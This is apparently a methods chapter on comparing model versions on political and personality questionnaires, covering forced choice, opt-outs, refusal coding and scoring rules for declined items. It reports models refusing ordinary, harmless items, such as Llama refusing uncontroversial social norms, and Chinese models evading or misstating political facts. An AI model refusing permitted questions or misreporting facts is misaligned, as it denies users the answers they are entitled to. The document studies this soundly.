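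The system prompt alone can have a large effect. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models in five deployment contexts. Changing the context shifted the models' preferences far more than rewording the question, reordering the options or changing the temperature, especially in subjective decisions. The neutral context produced a distinct set of preferences, not an average of the others. This is a reason to treat a blank or neutral system prompt as one more condition, rather than as showing what the model is really like. The researcher has to keep the system prompt the same for both versions.

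How to keep conditions the same across versions depends on the purpose of the comparison. Through an API, a researcher can usually use one system prompt for both versions, which isolates the change in the model. On a website, the developer's system prompt often changes along with the model, so the comparison covers both changes. That suits someone who wants to know what users now get, but it can't show whether the model or the system prompt caused a difference. The researcher should also avoid intermediaries. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers, after its scores differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points. Hung's requests went through OpenRouter, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

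### What a forced answer is worth

Even if forced choice gets both versions to rate every item, the ratings may be weak evidence of the versions' stances.

Part of the problem is that models learn to follow instructions. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic and medicine, with no correct option on the list. Post-trained models often picked a wrong option anyway, while base models, which haven't been post-trained, were better at declining, and larger ones more so. This compliance is obvious on an arithmetic question but can't be detected on an opinion question about taxes, which has no correct answer to check against. If the newer of two versions has had more training in following instructions, it may answer more items without having any more opinions.

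Forced answers can also change with trivial rewording. Röttger and colleagues asked the two models that complied best, Mistral v0.1 and the November GPT-3.5, for their views in ten nearly synonymous ways. The test scores economic views (negative is left) and social views (negative is libertarian). Mistral scored −3.6 on economic views and −5.2 on social views when asked for its "perspective", but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. Each model's two most extreme results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. Mistral answered every proposition, so missing answers don't explain its changes.

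A different form of forced choice may not do better, because models' answers can depend on the order of the options. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models to place themselves on a five-point scale between two opposing positions. The issues were ones on which reasonable people disagree without splitting along party lines, such as whether to legalise sex work or close nuclear power stations. Models rarely declared neutrality, their answers were often incoherent, and many weakly favoured whichever position came last.

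A preference for the last position can look like a change in stance. Take an invented example in which a model rates its support for position X from 1 to 5. Let r₁ be the rating when X comes first and r₂ the rating when X comes last. Then:

stance = (r₁ + r₂) / 2

order effect = (r₂ − r₁) / 2

An older version that rates X at 2 when it comes first and at 4 when it comes last has a stance of 3, midway between the two, and an order effect of 1. If the newer version rates X at 3 in both orders, it has the same stance and no order effect. But a researcher who always listed X first would see the rating rise from 2 to 3 and wrongly report that the model had become more favorable to X.

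The effect of option order on forced choices varies between models and between questions. In *PerSo* (2026), which asked models to choose between two people in persuasion scenarios, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the tested model slightly favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no lean in the other. It also picked the same winner in 98.6% of identical repeated requests, so repetition would not have revealed the effect. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose one position in the list up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 variants of the prompt. Researchers should run both orders on every item, because it isn't safe to measure a version's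 order effect once and subtract it everywhere. The forced-choice templates in *MillStone* do this, with some putting the position in favour first and others the position against.

Settings such as temperature seem to matter less than wording. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also tested its models on a second political questionnaire. The wording of the prompt significantly affected all four scores in every model, while none of the settings that control randomness did.

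Forced answers may not agree even with other structured ways of asking. Hung compared a forced choice between two outcomes with two formats that measured the penalty at which a model would stop collecting points. Across the 15 outcomes, the forced-choice ranking correlated at 0.01 with the ranking from one of these formats and −0.29 with the other, though a mistake in Hung's wording of the second format could explain the negative sign. The forced-choice ranking did correlate at 0.99 with the ranking from asking the model to predict its own choice, but that is nearly the same question. So a study can get consistent results by asking for the same forced choice in several similar ways without showing that the result holds more widely.

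Researchers can also check a forced answer against what the version writes without being forced. *IssueBench* (2025) asked models for help with writing about 212 political issues, and every model took a consistent stance on at least 70% of them. GPT-4o-mini was consistently for or against on 111 issues and consistently neutral or ambivalent on another 69, which tended to be the politically contested ones. Forced ratings from GPT-4o-mini on those 69 would have little support in its ordinary writing.

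### A neutral midpoint or an opt-out

Some questionnaires let a model avoid a question by choosing a neutral midpoint, such as "neither agree nor disagree", and others by choosing an opt-out option. Scorers count the midpoint as a rating, usually 3 on a five-point scale, but an opt-out as a non-answer.

Suppose an older version rates all ten items of a scale 5, and a newer version rates six of them 5 and avoids the other four. If the prompt offers only a midpoint (3) and the newer version chooses it for those four items, its score is 4.2, and it seems to have become more moderate. If the prompt offers only an opt-out, its average over the six answered items is still 5. The midpoint gives the more useful result if the newer version really is undecided on those four items. If it is withholding an opinion it would otherwise express, 4.2 mixes its stance with its reluctance to answer.

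How often models use a neutral option depends heavily on the question. They seldom chose the midpoint in Nikolaev's study, but they chose "equal preference" or "depends" at least 48% of the time in the earlier study of abstract values. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose between two options on questions involving gender stereotypes, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James. The questions were asked with and without an explicit opt-out, "Prefer not to answer". Llama 4 never chose the opt-out on one of the five sets of questions, while Qwen2.5 chose it 99.7% of the time on another.

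Even closely related models used the opt-out option differently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B opted out of 84.0% of the questions about who was likelier to have written a toxic statement, while the slightly newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B opted out of 24.9%. On a set of sentences from Reddit, the newer model opted out more often, 36.0% against 22.1%. The models differ in size, so this isn't a clean comparison of versions, but two researchers who each used only one of these sets would have drawn opposite conclusions about which model opts out more.

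Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the opt-out makes little difference to the remaining answers, rarely shifting the balance between the two options by more than 5 percentage points. Their figures for gender don't support this very well. The model's lean changed in size by 5 points or more in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and question set, and in 15 of the 20 combinations involving the two sets where models opted out most. For Llama 3.1 70B on hiring and similar decisions, the lean fell from 77.4% to 32.6% once the model could opt out. The opt-out seems fairly harmless when a model seldom uses it, but when a model uses it often, the remaining answers are a different selection.

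They also always put the opt-out last. If a version tends to pick the last option whatever it is, it will appear more reluctant to answer than it is, so it's better to put the opt-out first in half the runs.

An opt-out can also show whether the listed ratings are the problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reran some of its scenarios with a "None of the above" option and asked the model what it would recommend instead. In 96 responses the model still picked a listed option, and 77% of these matched its usual choice. In 40 it proposed an alternative, but coders could match most of these alternatives to a listed option. Similarly, a model that opts out of a questionnaire item to add a qualification may still have a rating to give. A short request for a reason helps distinguish it from a model that declines altogether.

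If the questionnaire already has a midpoint, I would keep it and add a separate opt-out, so that undecided answers can be told apart from refusals. If it has no midpoint, as with the Political Compass, adding one changes the scoring and breaks the comparison with published results. An opt-out doesn't change how the remaining options are scored, but it can change which of them a version chooses, so it's best to run the questionnaire both with and without it.

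### Conditions to run on both versions

No single prompt is good enough, because each one measures something different. I would run the following four on both versions:

| Condition | What the prompt asks | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | "What is your opinion on the following statement?", with no ratings listed | Whether the version takes a side by default, and which |
| Ratings listed | The same question with the questionnaire's ratings and no instruction to choose | How often it gives a rating unprompted |
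| Opt-out | The same, plus "I prefer not to answer" | How often it declines when declining is easy, and its stance when it doesn't |
| Forced choice | The ratings, with "Choose one of these options. Answer only with its label" | What it picks if it has to |

The open question takes more work to analyse because someone has to read or classify the responses, but it's still worth including. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with open-text ones for similar reasons. Multiple choice gives easily compared numbers, but models may tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Open text is closer to how people use a chatbot. Researchers who care more about what users see than about the model's stated opinions can replace the open question with a writing request like those in *IssueBench*.

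The forced-choice instruction should be mild. Threats made Llama 2 stop answering, and the two Mistral-based models that didn't comply fully complied most with the mildest instruction. If one version still declines, the researcher should report that and not strengthen the wording for that version alone. Using whichever wording gets the most answers from each version makes the answer rates more equal, but a difference in scores could then come from the wording. If a second instruction seems necessary, both versions should get it.

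I would use five paraphrases for each of the three conditions that list ratings, and run every item with the ratings in both orders. The 62 Political Compass propositions would then need 62 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 1,860 requests per version, plus 62 × 5 = 310 for the open question. Paraphrasing is a better use of requests than sending one prompt ten times. In Hung's data, doubling the repetitions from five to ten would have raised a measure of reliability from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the question formats would have raised it to 0.516. Some identical repeats are still useful for finding versions that refuse only occasionally, as GPT-5.1 Chat did.

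Everything else should be the same for both versions:

- the interface, and the system prompt if the researcher can set it
- the temperature and any setting for extended reasoning
- a limit on response length that is generous enough for the wordier version
- a fresh conversation for every item
- the dates, with both versions tested within a few days of each other

Trying a handful of items on both versions first helps catch format errors and cut-off responses. The researcher should then finalize the prompts before looking at any scores, because with four conditions and five paraphrases, some combination will nearly always show a shift.

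## Telling refusals from other responses, and finding which items each version declines

Running all four conditions on the Political Compass gives 2,170 responses per version. Before scoring, the researcher has to sort these into ratings and non-answers, which social scientists call coding. The coder, whether a person or a program, will make some mistakes. These have little effect on the comparison if they are equally common for both versions, but if the coder misreads one version more often, the comparison will show a change that never happened.

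### Seven classes of response

Almost every model response falls into one of seven classes. The examples are invented responses to the questionnaire item "The rich are too highly taxed", and some of the prompts include a neutral option or an opt-out.

| Class | Example | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | "Disagree. Top earners can afford to pay more." | The rating |
| Neutral rating | "Neither agree nor disagree", picked from the list | The midpoint, as a rating |
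| Hedge | "Some economists say high taxes deter investment, while others worry more about inequality." | A non-answer, and the side it favours, if any |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions on taxation." | A non-answer, and the stated reason |
| Opt-out | "I prefer not to answer", picked from the list | A non-answer |
| Format error | "Somewhat disagree", which isn't on the list, or a response that stops mid-sentence | A non-answer, and the raw text |
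| Empty or filtered output | No text, or an error notice from the provider | A non-answer, and any error code |

Hedges and refusals are the hardest to tell apart, because many responses are a bit of both. Röttger and colleagues took 100 invalid responses to their plain Political Compass prompt, ten from each model, and two of them read every one. In 95, the model said that it couldn't express an opinion. But it argued both sides of the proposition in 63 and one side in 22. The annotators judged that it had refused to answer in only six. In the remaining nine, it neither argued the proposition nor refused to answer.

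The same 100 responses therefore have a refusal rate of 95% if every response with a disclaimer counts as a refusal, and 6% by the annotators' labels. It's best to classify each response by what it does apart from the disclaimer, and to record the disclaimer in a separate yes-or-no column. The 85 responses that argued for one or both sides then count as hedges. The separate column also helps when comparing versions, since a newer version may drop the disclaimer but hedge as before.

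A few other cases need a rule in advance. A response that says the model has no opinions but then picks "disagree" is a rating. A response that argues for one side without picking an option is a hedge, and the researcher can note the side without turning it into a number. Some responses are still hard to classify. One small model, given the statement that it can be mean to others, replied that it had no emotions and "cannot be mean to others or have any personal traits". Refusal is the better label here, even though the reply sounds like strong disagreement, because the model's reason applies equally to every other item on the test.

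A single rule for all non-answers hides these differences. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral dilemmas to a range of models, and its rule for refusals flagged 121 responses from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 118 of them, the model had discussed the dilemma and objected only to answering a moral question with a number, which makes them hedges in the scheme above. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), many apparent refusals were format errors.

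Technical failures also need their own class, because they don't show whether a model was willing to answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* recorded 173 refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tax accountant role, plus seven technical failures.

### How often coders get it wrong

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automatic ways to detect refusals: searching for key phrases, running a classifier trained for the purpose, and asking a general language model to judge each response. Human raters are slower, and researchers mostly use them to check the automatic methods.

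Phrase searches are cheap and easy to repeat, but they go wrong in ways that matter for questionnaires. The word "disagree" contains "agree", and a careless search for option A will find it in "As an AI". Apologies are a problem as well. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a patient it is sorry to hear about their discomfort and then offers advice, which a search for "sorry" counts as a refusal. The phrase list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I do not", which would also catch "I do not agree with this statement", a perfectly good rating. (In that study, people reviewed the responses after the search.)

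Phrase searches do fairly well on ordinary chat models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a phrase search matched the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched it on 96.3%. Both figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. Refusals are harder to detect in base models because these models don't use stock refusal phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a phrase search found refusals in 0.4% of a base model's responses, while a classifier found them in 3.2%. For fine-tuned versions of the same model, the phrase search usually found more refusals than the classifier. David Rozado, who tested the politics of many models, found that his automatic coder matched human ratings 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models.

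A language model can apply a written definition of refusal, but a weak one may apply it badly. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used phrase matching followed by a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, as a judge. Three people reviewed 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. A rule that matched these human verdicts well flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 labelled refusals as probable answers. These checks covered only responses labelled as refusals, so they don't show how many refusals the judge missed.

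Stronger judge models probably do better. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its judge, with 25 worked examples in the instructions, and found moderate to high agreement with human labels on 100 responses. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judge may itself decline to process sensitive text, and those cases need checking by hand.

Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. Röttger's two annotators agreed on every disclaimer but disagreed about the main label for 18 of the 100 responses. Ten of those disagreements were over whether the response was a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, added a category of partial refusals for responses that comply but include a disclaimer or an element of refusal. Two outside annotators had fairly high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement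 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Most of these checks used requests that are harmful or sound harmful, where a refusal usually means not helping. Questionnaires produce far more hedges, which annotators find hardest to classify, so error rates are probably higher there.

### A coder that fits one version and fails on the next

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 research papers and told it to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March 2023 version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version put its answers in brackets but capitalised the first letter. A program that looked for "[yes]" or "[no]" would have recognised 199 of the March answers and one of the June answers.

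The same thing can happen on a questionnaire. If a program expects "[disagree]" and the newer version writes "[Disagree]", the program counts almost every rating as a format error, and the newer version seems to have stopped answering. Ignoring capitalization fixes this, but the next version may put its ratings in bold or begin with a sentence of explanation.

Counting badly formatted answers as failures can even reverse the apparent change between versions. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's outputs that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started adding formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed them, the June version passed 70% of the time and the March version still passed 52%. In another task, the March version broke the format, and a question-answering program could not read its responses. GPT-4's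 score on that task rose from 1.2% to 37.8% in June, partly because the June version followed the format better.

The wording of refusals also changes between versions. The March version explained its refusals of sensitive questions in a full paragraph, while the June version often wrote a single line of apology. The average response to these questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. Some coders treat a short response as a clue that the model refused, so they could miss refusals that come with an explanation. Chen and colleagues labelled these responses by hand because they thought automatic coding was too unreliable.

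The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the coder catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly calls refusals. Then:

observed rate = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Suppose both versions refuse 30% of the time, and a phrase list built on the older version wrongly flags 2% of the other responses from each. If the list catches 95% of the older version's refusals, the observed rate is 29.9%. If the newer version words its refusals differently and the list catches only 60% of them, its observed rate is 19.4%. The researcher would report that refusals had fallen by about a third, although the true rate had not changed.

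If the researcher knows s and f for each version, the true rate is (observed − f) / (s − f), which gives 30% again for the newer version. Estimating s and f means hand-coding a sample from each version, including responses the program did not flag. In this example, a hundred responses per version would contain only about 30 refusals, so a few hundred would be better.

Khorramrouz and Levy rebuilt their phrase list for each model from that model's most common responses, then passed whatever the list didn't catch to a language model. The list handled about 72% of responses, and the whole procedure had an F1 score of about 92.5% against 500 hand-labelled responses. Rebuilding the list for each version also makes sense. But they seem to have used each model to judge its own responses, which is risky in a comparison because the two versions would have different judges. It's better to use one fixed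 release of a third model, and to hide from human raters which version wrote which response.

### The item-by-version table

Once the coding is done, each item falls into one of four groups: both versions answered it, only the older one did, only the newer one did, or neither did. Overall answer rates don't determine the sizes of these groups. In each of two invented comparisons on the 62 Political Compass propositions, the older version answers 50 and the newer one answers 44.

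| | Both answered | Older only | Newer only | Neither | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 62 |
| Comparison 2 | 44 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 62 |

In the first comparison, the newer version stopped answering ten items and started answering four, so 14 items count towards only one version's score. In the second, it stopped answering six and started answering none. The two comparisons would look the same in a published study that gives only answer rates.

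Answer rates do limit the values in the table. If the versions answer m and n of N items, the number of matched items, which both answered, is at most the smaller of m and n, and at least m + n − N, or zero if that is negative. Here the number must be between 32 and 44. For the two GPT-4 versions on the opinion polls, it must be between 297 and 333, a narrow range because the March version answered nearly every question.

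McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) is the usual way to check whether one version declines more items than the other by more than chance would explain. This paired test compares the versions item by item and ignores items that both answered or both declined, because these don't favour either version. If the versions were equally prone to decline, each remaining item would be as likely to have been declined by only the older version as by only the newer one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the actual one.

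In Comparison 1 the split is 10 to 4, and 14 fair tosses are at least that lopsided 18% of the time. In Comparison 2 the split is 6 to 0, which has a probability of only 3%. So the same six-item fall in answers is weak evidence in one case and fairly good evidence in the other. With larger counts, where b and c are the numbers of "older only" and "newer only" items, there is a shortcut:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

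A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5%.

The test has two limits. First, it measures changes in willingness to answer and doesn't show whether any rating changed. If ten items go from answered to declined and ten go from declined to answered, the p-value is 1, although 20 items now differ between the two scores. Second, it treats items as independent. If the newer version starts to decline all 11 propositions about religion and sex and nothing else changes, the p-value is about 0.001, but the developer may have made only one change, to how the model handles sensitive topics. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related items, as *Poli-Bias* did for prompts built from the same template (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026). The Political Compass has only six topics, too few for that to work well, so it's more informative to print the table separately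 for each topic.

### Repeated runs

A model that declines an item once may answer it the next time. If a version answers an item with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two runs of that version answers it is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Running each version only once will therefore put some items into "older only" or "newer only" by chance.

The simplest check is to build the same table from two separate runs of the older version. If the model answers eight items in only one of the two runs, a difference of ten items between versions is weak evidence of a change. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice, the results differed on about 42 questions for one version and 105 for the other, so even a model that answers nearly everything can vary a good deal from run to run.

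With ten runs per version, the researcher doesn't have to classify each item as strictly answered or declined. Suppose the older version answers an item in eight of ten runs and the newer one in three. If the runs are independent, the item adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to "both", 0.56 to "older only", 0.06 to "newer only" and 0.14 to "neither". Summing these over all the items gives the expected number of items in each cell of the table.

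A paired test for repeated runs works in much the same way as McNemar's:

1. For each item, subtract the older version's answer rate from the newer version's.
2. Average the differences over all items.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and average again, several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

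In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, many models gave a valid decision on every dilemma within one or two attempts, but others kept failing. Small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on the final response rate.

### Which items models decline

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave eight models four existing personality tests, using three prompt templates for each. Their program first looked for one of the listed options in the response, and if there was none it checked whether the response began with a phrase such as "As an AI". These are the refusal rates for the older Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items:

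| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 97.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 86.4% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B SFT | 81.8% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 29.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 100% | 54.5% | 11.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 100% | 97.7% | 95.5% |

The last two rows are the closest to a comparison of versions, because the DPO model is Tulu 2 after a further round of training on preferred responses. With the third template, Tulu 2 answered 39 of the 44 items and the DPO model answered two. Both models therefore answered at most two of the same items, which is too few to tell whether the extra training changed the model's self-described personality. With the first template, the two models look identical because neither answered any items.

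A model's refusal rate on one test can reveal little about its rate on another. Gemma 2B answered almost every Big Five item, but it refused 98.5% of a large set of yes-or-no statements when Lee and colleagues used the third template.

The researchers then built their own test, TRAIT, with 8,000 questions that ask for advice, such as how to spend time at a country fair. Some of the suggested replies reflect a trait and others don't. The highest refusal rate was 28.6%, for Mistral 7B SFT with the first template, and no model refused any question with the other two templates. So models that won't say whether they are talkative will readily give advice. But TRAIT measures what a model advises other people to do instead of how it describes itself.

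All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Refusals were much rarer on the moral dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, where 4.3% of the main trials carried the refusal flag. Most of these refusals came from two of the 20 items, both about vets, which some providers' filters blocked. The main comparison excludes those two items. Of Gemini's 118 objections to giving a number, 81 were on two items about assisted suicide.

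In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), models rated everyday rules of conduct, and the largest and smallest versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused more often than the other models. Some refusals concerned suicide, which is understandable. But the largest Llama also refused to rate the statements that it's normal for married couples to have sexual relations and that it's wrong to be a pervert. Very few people would find either statement controversial, so the subject of sex probably triggered these refusals, rather than any difficulty in the judgement.

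The clearest case of uneven refusal is on questions about Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 such questions, in 100 separate conversations for most models. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60.2% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and American models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English.

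Pan and Xu had marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive, because the government allows discussion of them or publicises its own account. The Chinese models refused these far less often than the full set. If they had refused mainly because they were weaker, the two rates should have been similar. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu say this is consistent with regulation having an effect but doesn't establish it, partly because ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

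Their coder combined a phrase list with a limit of 100 characters, counted empty replies as refusals, and agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. But some responses that count as answers left out as much information as a refusal would. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The researchers could catch such responses because their questions have correct answers. On an opinion questionnaire, there is no correct answer to check against, so a rating that a model gives only to avoid a sensitive item looks the same as any other.

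### What uneven refusals say about the missing answers

Dropped connections affect every item equally, but a version may decline some items far more often than others. Such uneven gaps are not necessarily missing not at random. A version might decline every item about religion whatever it would have answered, in which case the chance of a gap depends on the topic, which the researcher knows. The average over the remaining items could still be misleading if the religious items would have been rated differently, but the researcher can at least compare the versions topic by topic.

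A more direct check is to use the item-by-version table to compare the older version's ratings in the "both" and "older only" groups. Suppose that in Comparison 1 the older version chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on four of the 40 items both versions answered, and on seven of the ten that the newer version declined. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The newer version is mostly declining items that the older version rated at the extremes. This doesn't prove that the missing answers are missing not at random, because the older ratings might account for the whole pattern. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that they aren't, since the newer version's underlying ratings may have shifted on exactly the items it now declines.

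The reason a model gives for refusing can also suggest how it would have answered. Lee and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B whether it would say that honesty is not the best policy and that deception is sometimes necessary. It replied, "I cannot provide a statement that promotes dishonesty and manipulation." A model that declines for this reason would presumably have answered no. Leaving out its refusals would then remove mostly low ratings on the manipulativeness scale and make the model look more manipulative than it is. A refusal on the grounds that an AI has no personality doesn't indicate what the answer would have been. Coders should therefore record the stated reason, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* does in its classification of refusals, but it is only weak evidence because it may be a stock phrase from training.

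Paired items give stronger evidence. Abboud and colleagues described imaginary violations of international law to seven open models, then swapped the two countries and changed nothing else. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%. For the other models the figure was at most 2.8%. Both halves of a pair have the same topic, so a general reluctance to discuss war can't explain a one-sided response. On a questionnaire, pairing each proposition with its opposite, as suggested earlier for the tax item, controls for topic in the same way. If a version rates one and declines the other, its refusals probably depend on the answer it would have given.

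Symmetrical refusals can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got the best even-handedness score in the study, which Abboud and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to refuse both halves of a pair. On a questionnaire with balanced items, declining both halves of every pair would preserve the balance but reveal nothing about a version's stance on those subjects.

Uneven refusals also tend to remove the items that matter most. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* dropped every question that at least one model refused completely, so that all models could be compared on the same set. This removed the left-right scale, probably the survey's most direct measure of political position.

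## Leaving out, filling in or asking again: what each scoring rule does

After coding the responses, a researcher has a list of ratings for each version, with some gaps, and needs a rule for turning each list into a score. Some published studies leave declined items out, some put a number in their place, and some ask again until the model answers. The choice of rule can change a score more than moving from one version to the next does.

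### One example under six rules

An invented questionnaire has ten items, rated from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). The older version gives −1 on items 1 to 6 and +1 on items 7 to 10, so its mean score is −0.2. The newer version declines items 1 to 4 and gives the same ratings as the older one on items 5 to 10.

| Rule | What it does with items 1 to 4 | Newer version's score | Apparent change |
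| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusion | Leaves them out for the newer version only | +0.33 | +0.53 |
| Matched items | Leaves them out for both versions | +0.33 (older version also +0.33) | 0 |
| Neutral fill | Counts each as 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Random fill | Draws a rating at random for each | +0.2 on average | +0.4 on average |
| Extreme fill | Counts each as +2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Carry-forward | Reuses the older version's −1 | −0.2 | 0 |

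From the same responses, a researcher could report no change at all or a shift of more than a point to the right.

Apart from matched items, which also changes the older version's score, all of these rules fit one formula. Let q be the share of items that the newer version answered, m the average of the ratings it gave, and c the average value that the rule puts in the gaps. Then:

score = q × m + (1 − q) × c

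Here q is 0.6 and m is 0.33, so the score is 0.2 + 0.4c. Leaving items out gives the same score as setting c equal to m, which fills every gap with +0.33. Exclusion therefore still involves a guess, and an odd one for four items that the older version answered on the left.

Now suppose the newer version would have rated items 1 to 4 at +1 if it had answered. Its full score would have been +0.6, a true shift of 0.8 to the right. The recorded responses would be the same, so every rule would give the same result as before, and carry-forward and matched items would still show no change.

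The true change is 0 if the newer version's hidden ratings are still −1, and 0.8 if they are now +1. Any rule gives the same figure in both cases, so it must be off by at least 0.4 in one of them. Neutral fill is off by 0.4 in both, while carry-forward is correct if the ratings are still −1 and off by 0.8 if they are now +1. To judge which case is more likely, the researcher needs evidence from outside these responses, such as forced-choice ratings or paired items.

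### Leaving items out

Researchers who exclude missing answers can drop them for one version, for both versions, or for every model in the study. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* dropped them for every model. The researchers put 53 question wordings from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. They removed eight wordings, including the left-right scale, because at least one model had refused them completely. They then gave each model an alignment score between 0 and 1, which measures how close its answers were to those of about 50,000 survey respondents.

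The study includes older and newer models from the same developers and scores them with and without the eight wordings, though it wasn't designed to compare versions. The table gives two of these older-newer pairs.

| Model | Refusal rate | Score on all 53 wordings | Score on the 45 shared wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 0.705 | 0.703 |
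| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |

Claude's refusal rate more than doubled between versions, but its score rose by about 0.04 whichever set the researchers used, so uneven refusals don't seem to explain the rise. The researchers mention that Opus 4.7 tends to choose the midpoint of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The rise could therefore reflect more midpoint answers instead of a change in values.

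The two GPT versions score almost the same on the full set, and GPT-5.5 scores about 0.01 lower on the shared set. I wouldn't read much into these differences, because the two versions' confidence intervals overlapped almost completely when the researchers also allowed for variation in the models' own answers.

Dropping an item for every model when any one of them refuses it makes each model's score depend on which other models were tested. GPT-5.2 answered 51 of the 53 wordings at least once and GPT-5.5 answered 52, so they have at least 50 in common. The shared set has only 45 because other models refused the rest. Limiting the scores to the shared set lowered GPT-5.5's by 0.026 and Opus 4.7's by 0.001, which widened the gap between them from 0.139 to 0.164. Adding an eleventh model that refused other questions could have changed every score again. A comparison of two versions should drop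 only the items that at least one of those two declined.

A question stayed in the shared set if every model answered it at least once in 20 attempts. A model that answers a question only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of meeting that threshold, and its "majority" answer may then rest on a single response. Across resamples of the responses, the number of shared questions varied between 41 and 45, so the inclusion of a few questions depended on a handful of valid answers.

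A stricter form of exclusion drops any model that misses even one item. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality and emotion. They estimated each item's weight using only the models that had given a valid rating to every item on that questionnaire. Thirty-nine models met this condition on the BFI-2, but only 13 did on a questionnaire about inner speech and nine on one about anxiety, although both have fewer items.

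Only two models qualified on COPE, a questionnaire about how people cope with stress. The researchers removed the 30 items that both models rated the same, since those items couldn't distinguish between them. A single dimension then explained 100% of the variation in the remaining 30 items, but as the paper points out, this always happens with only two respondents.

The paper counts any unusable response as missing and doesn't attribute the COPE gaps to refusals. Only two models completed the questionnaire under any of the three prompts, one of which told the model to answer as a typical human. A model reluctant to describe itself could still have described a typical human, so I suspect a problem with the questionnaire's format or the program that read the responses. Excluding incomplete questionnaires doesn't work for comparing two versions, because a single refusal by either version would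 leave nothing to compare.

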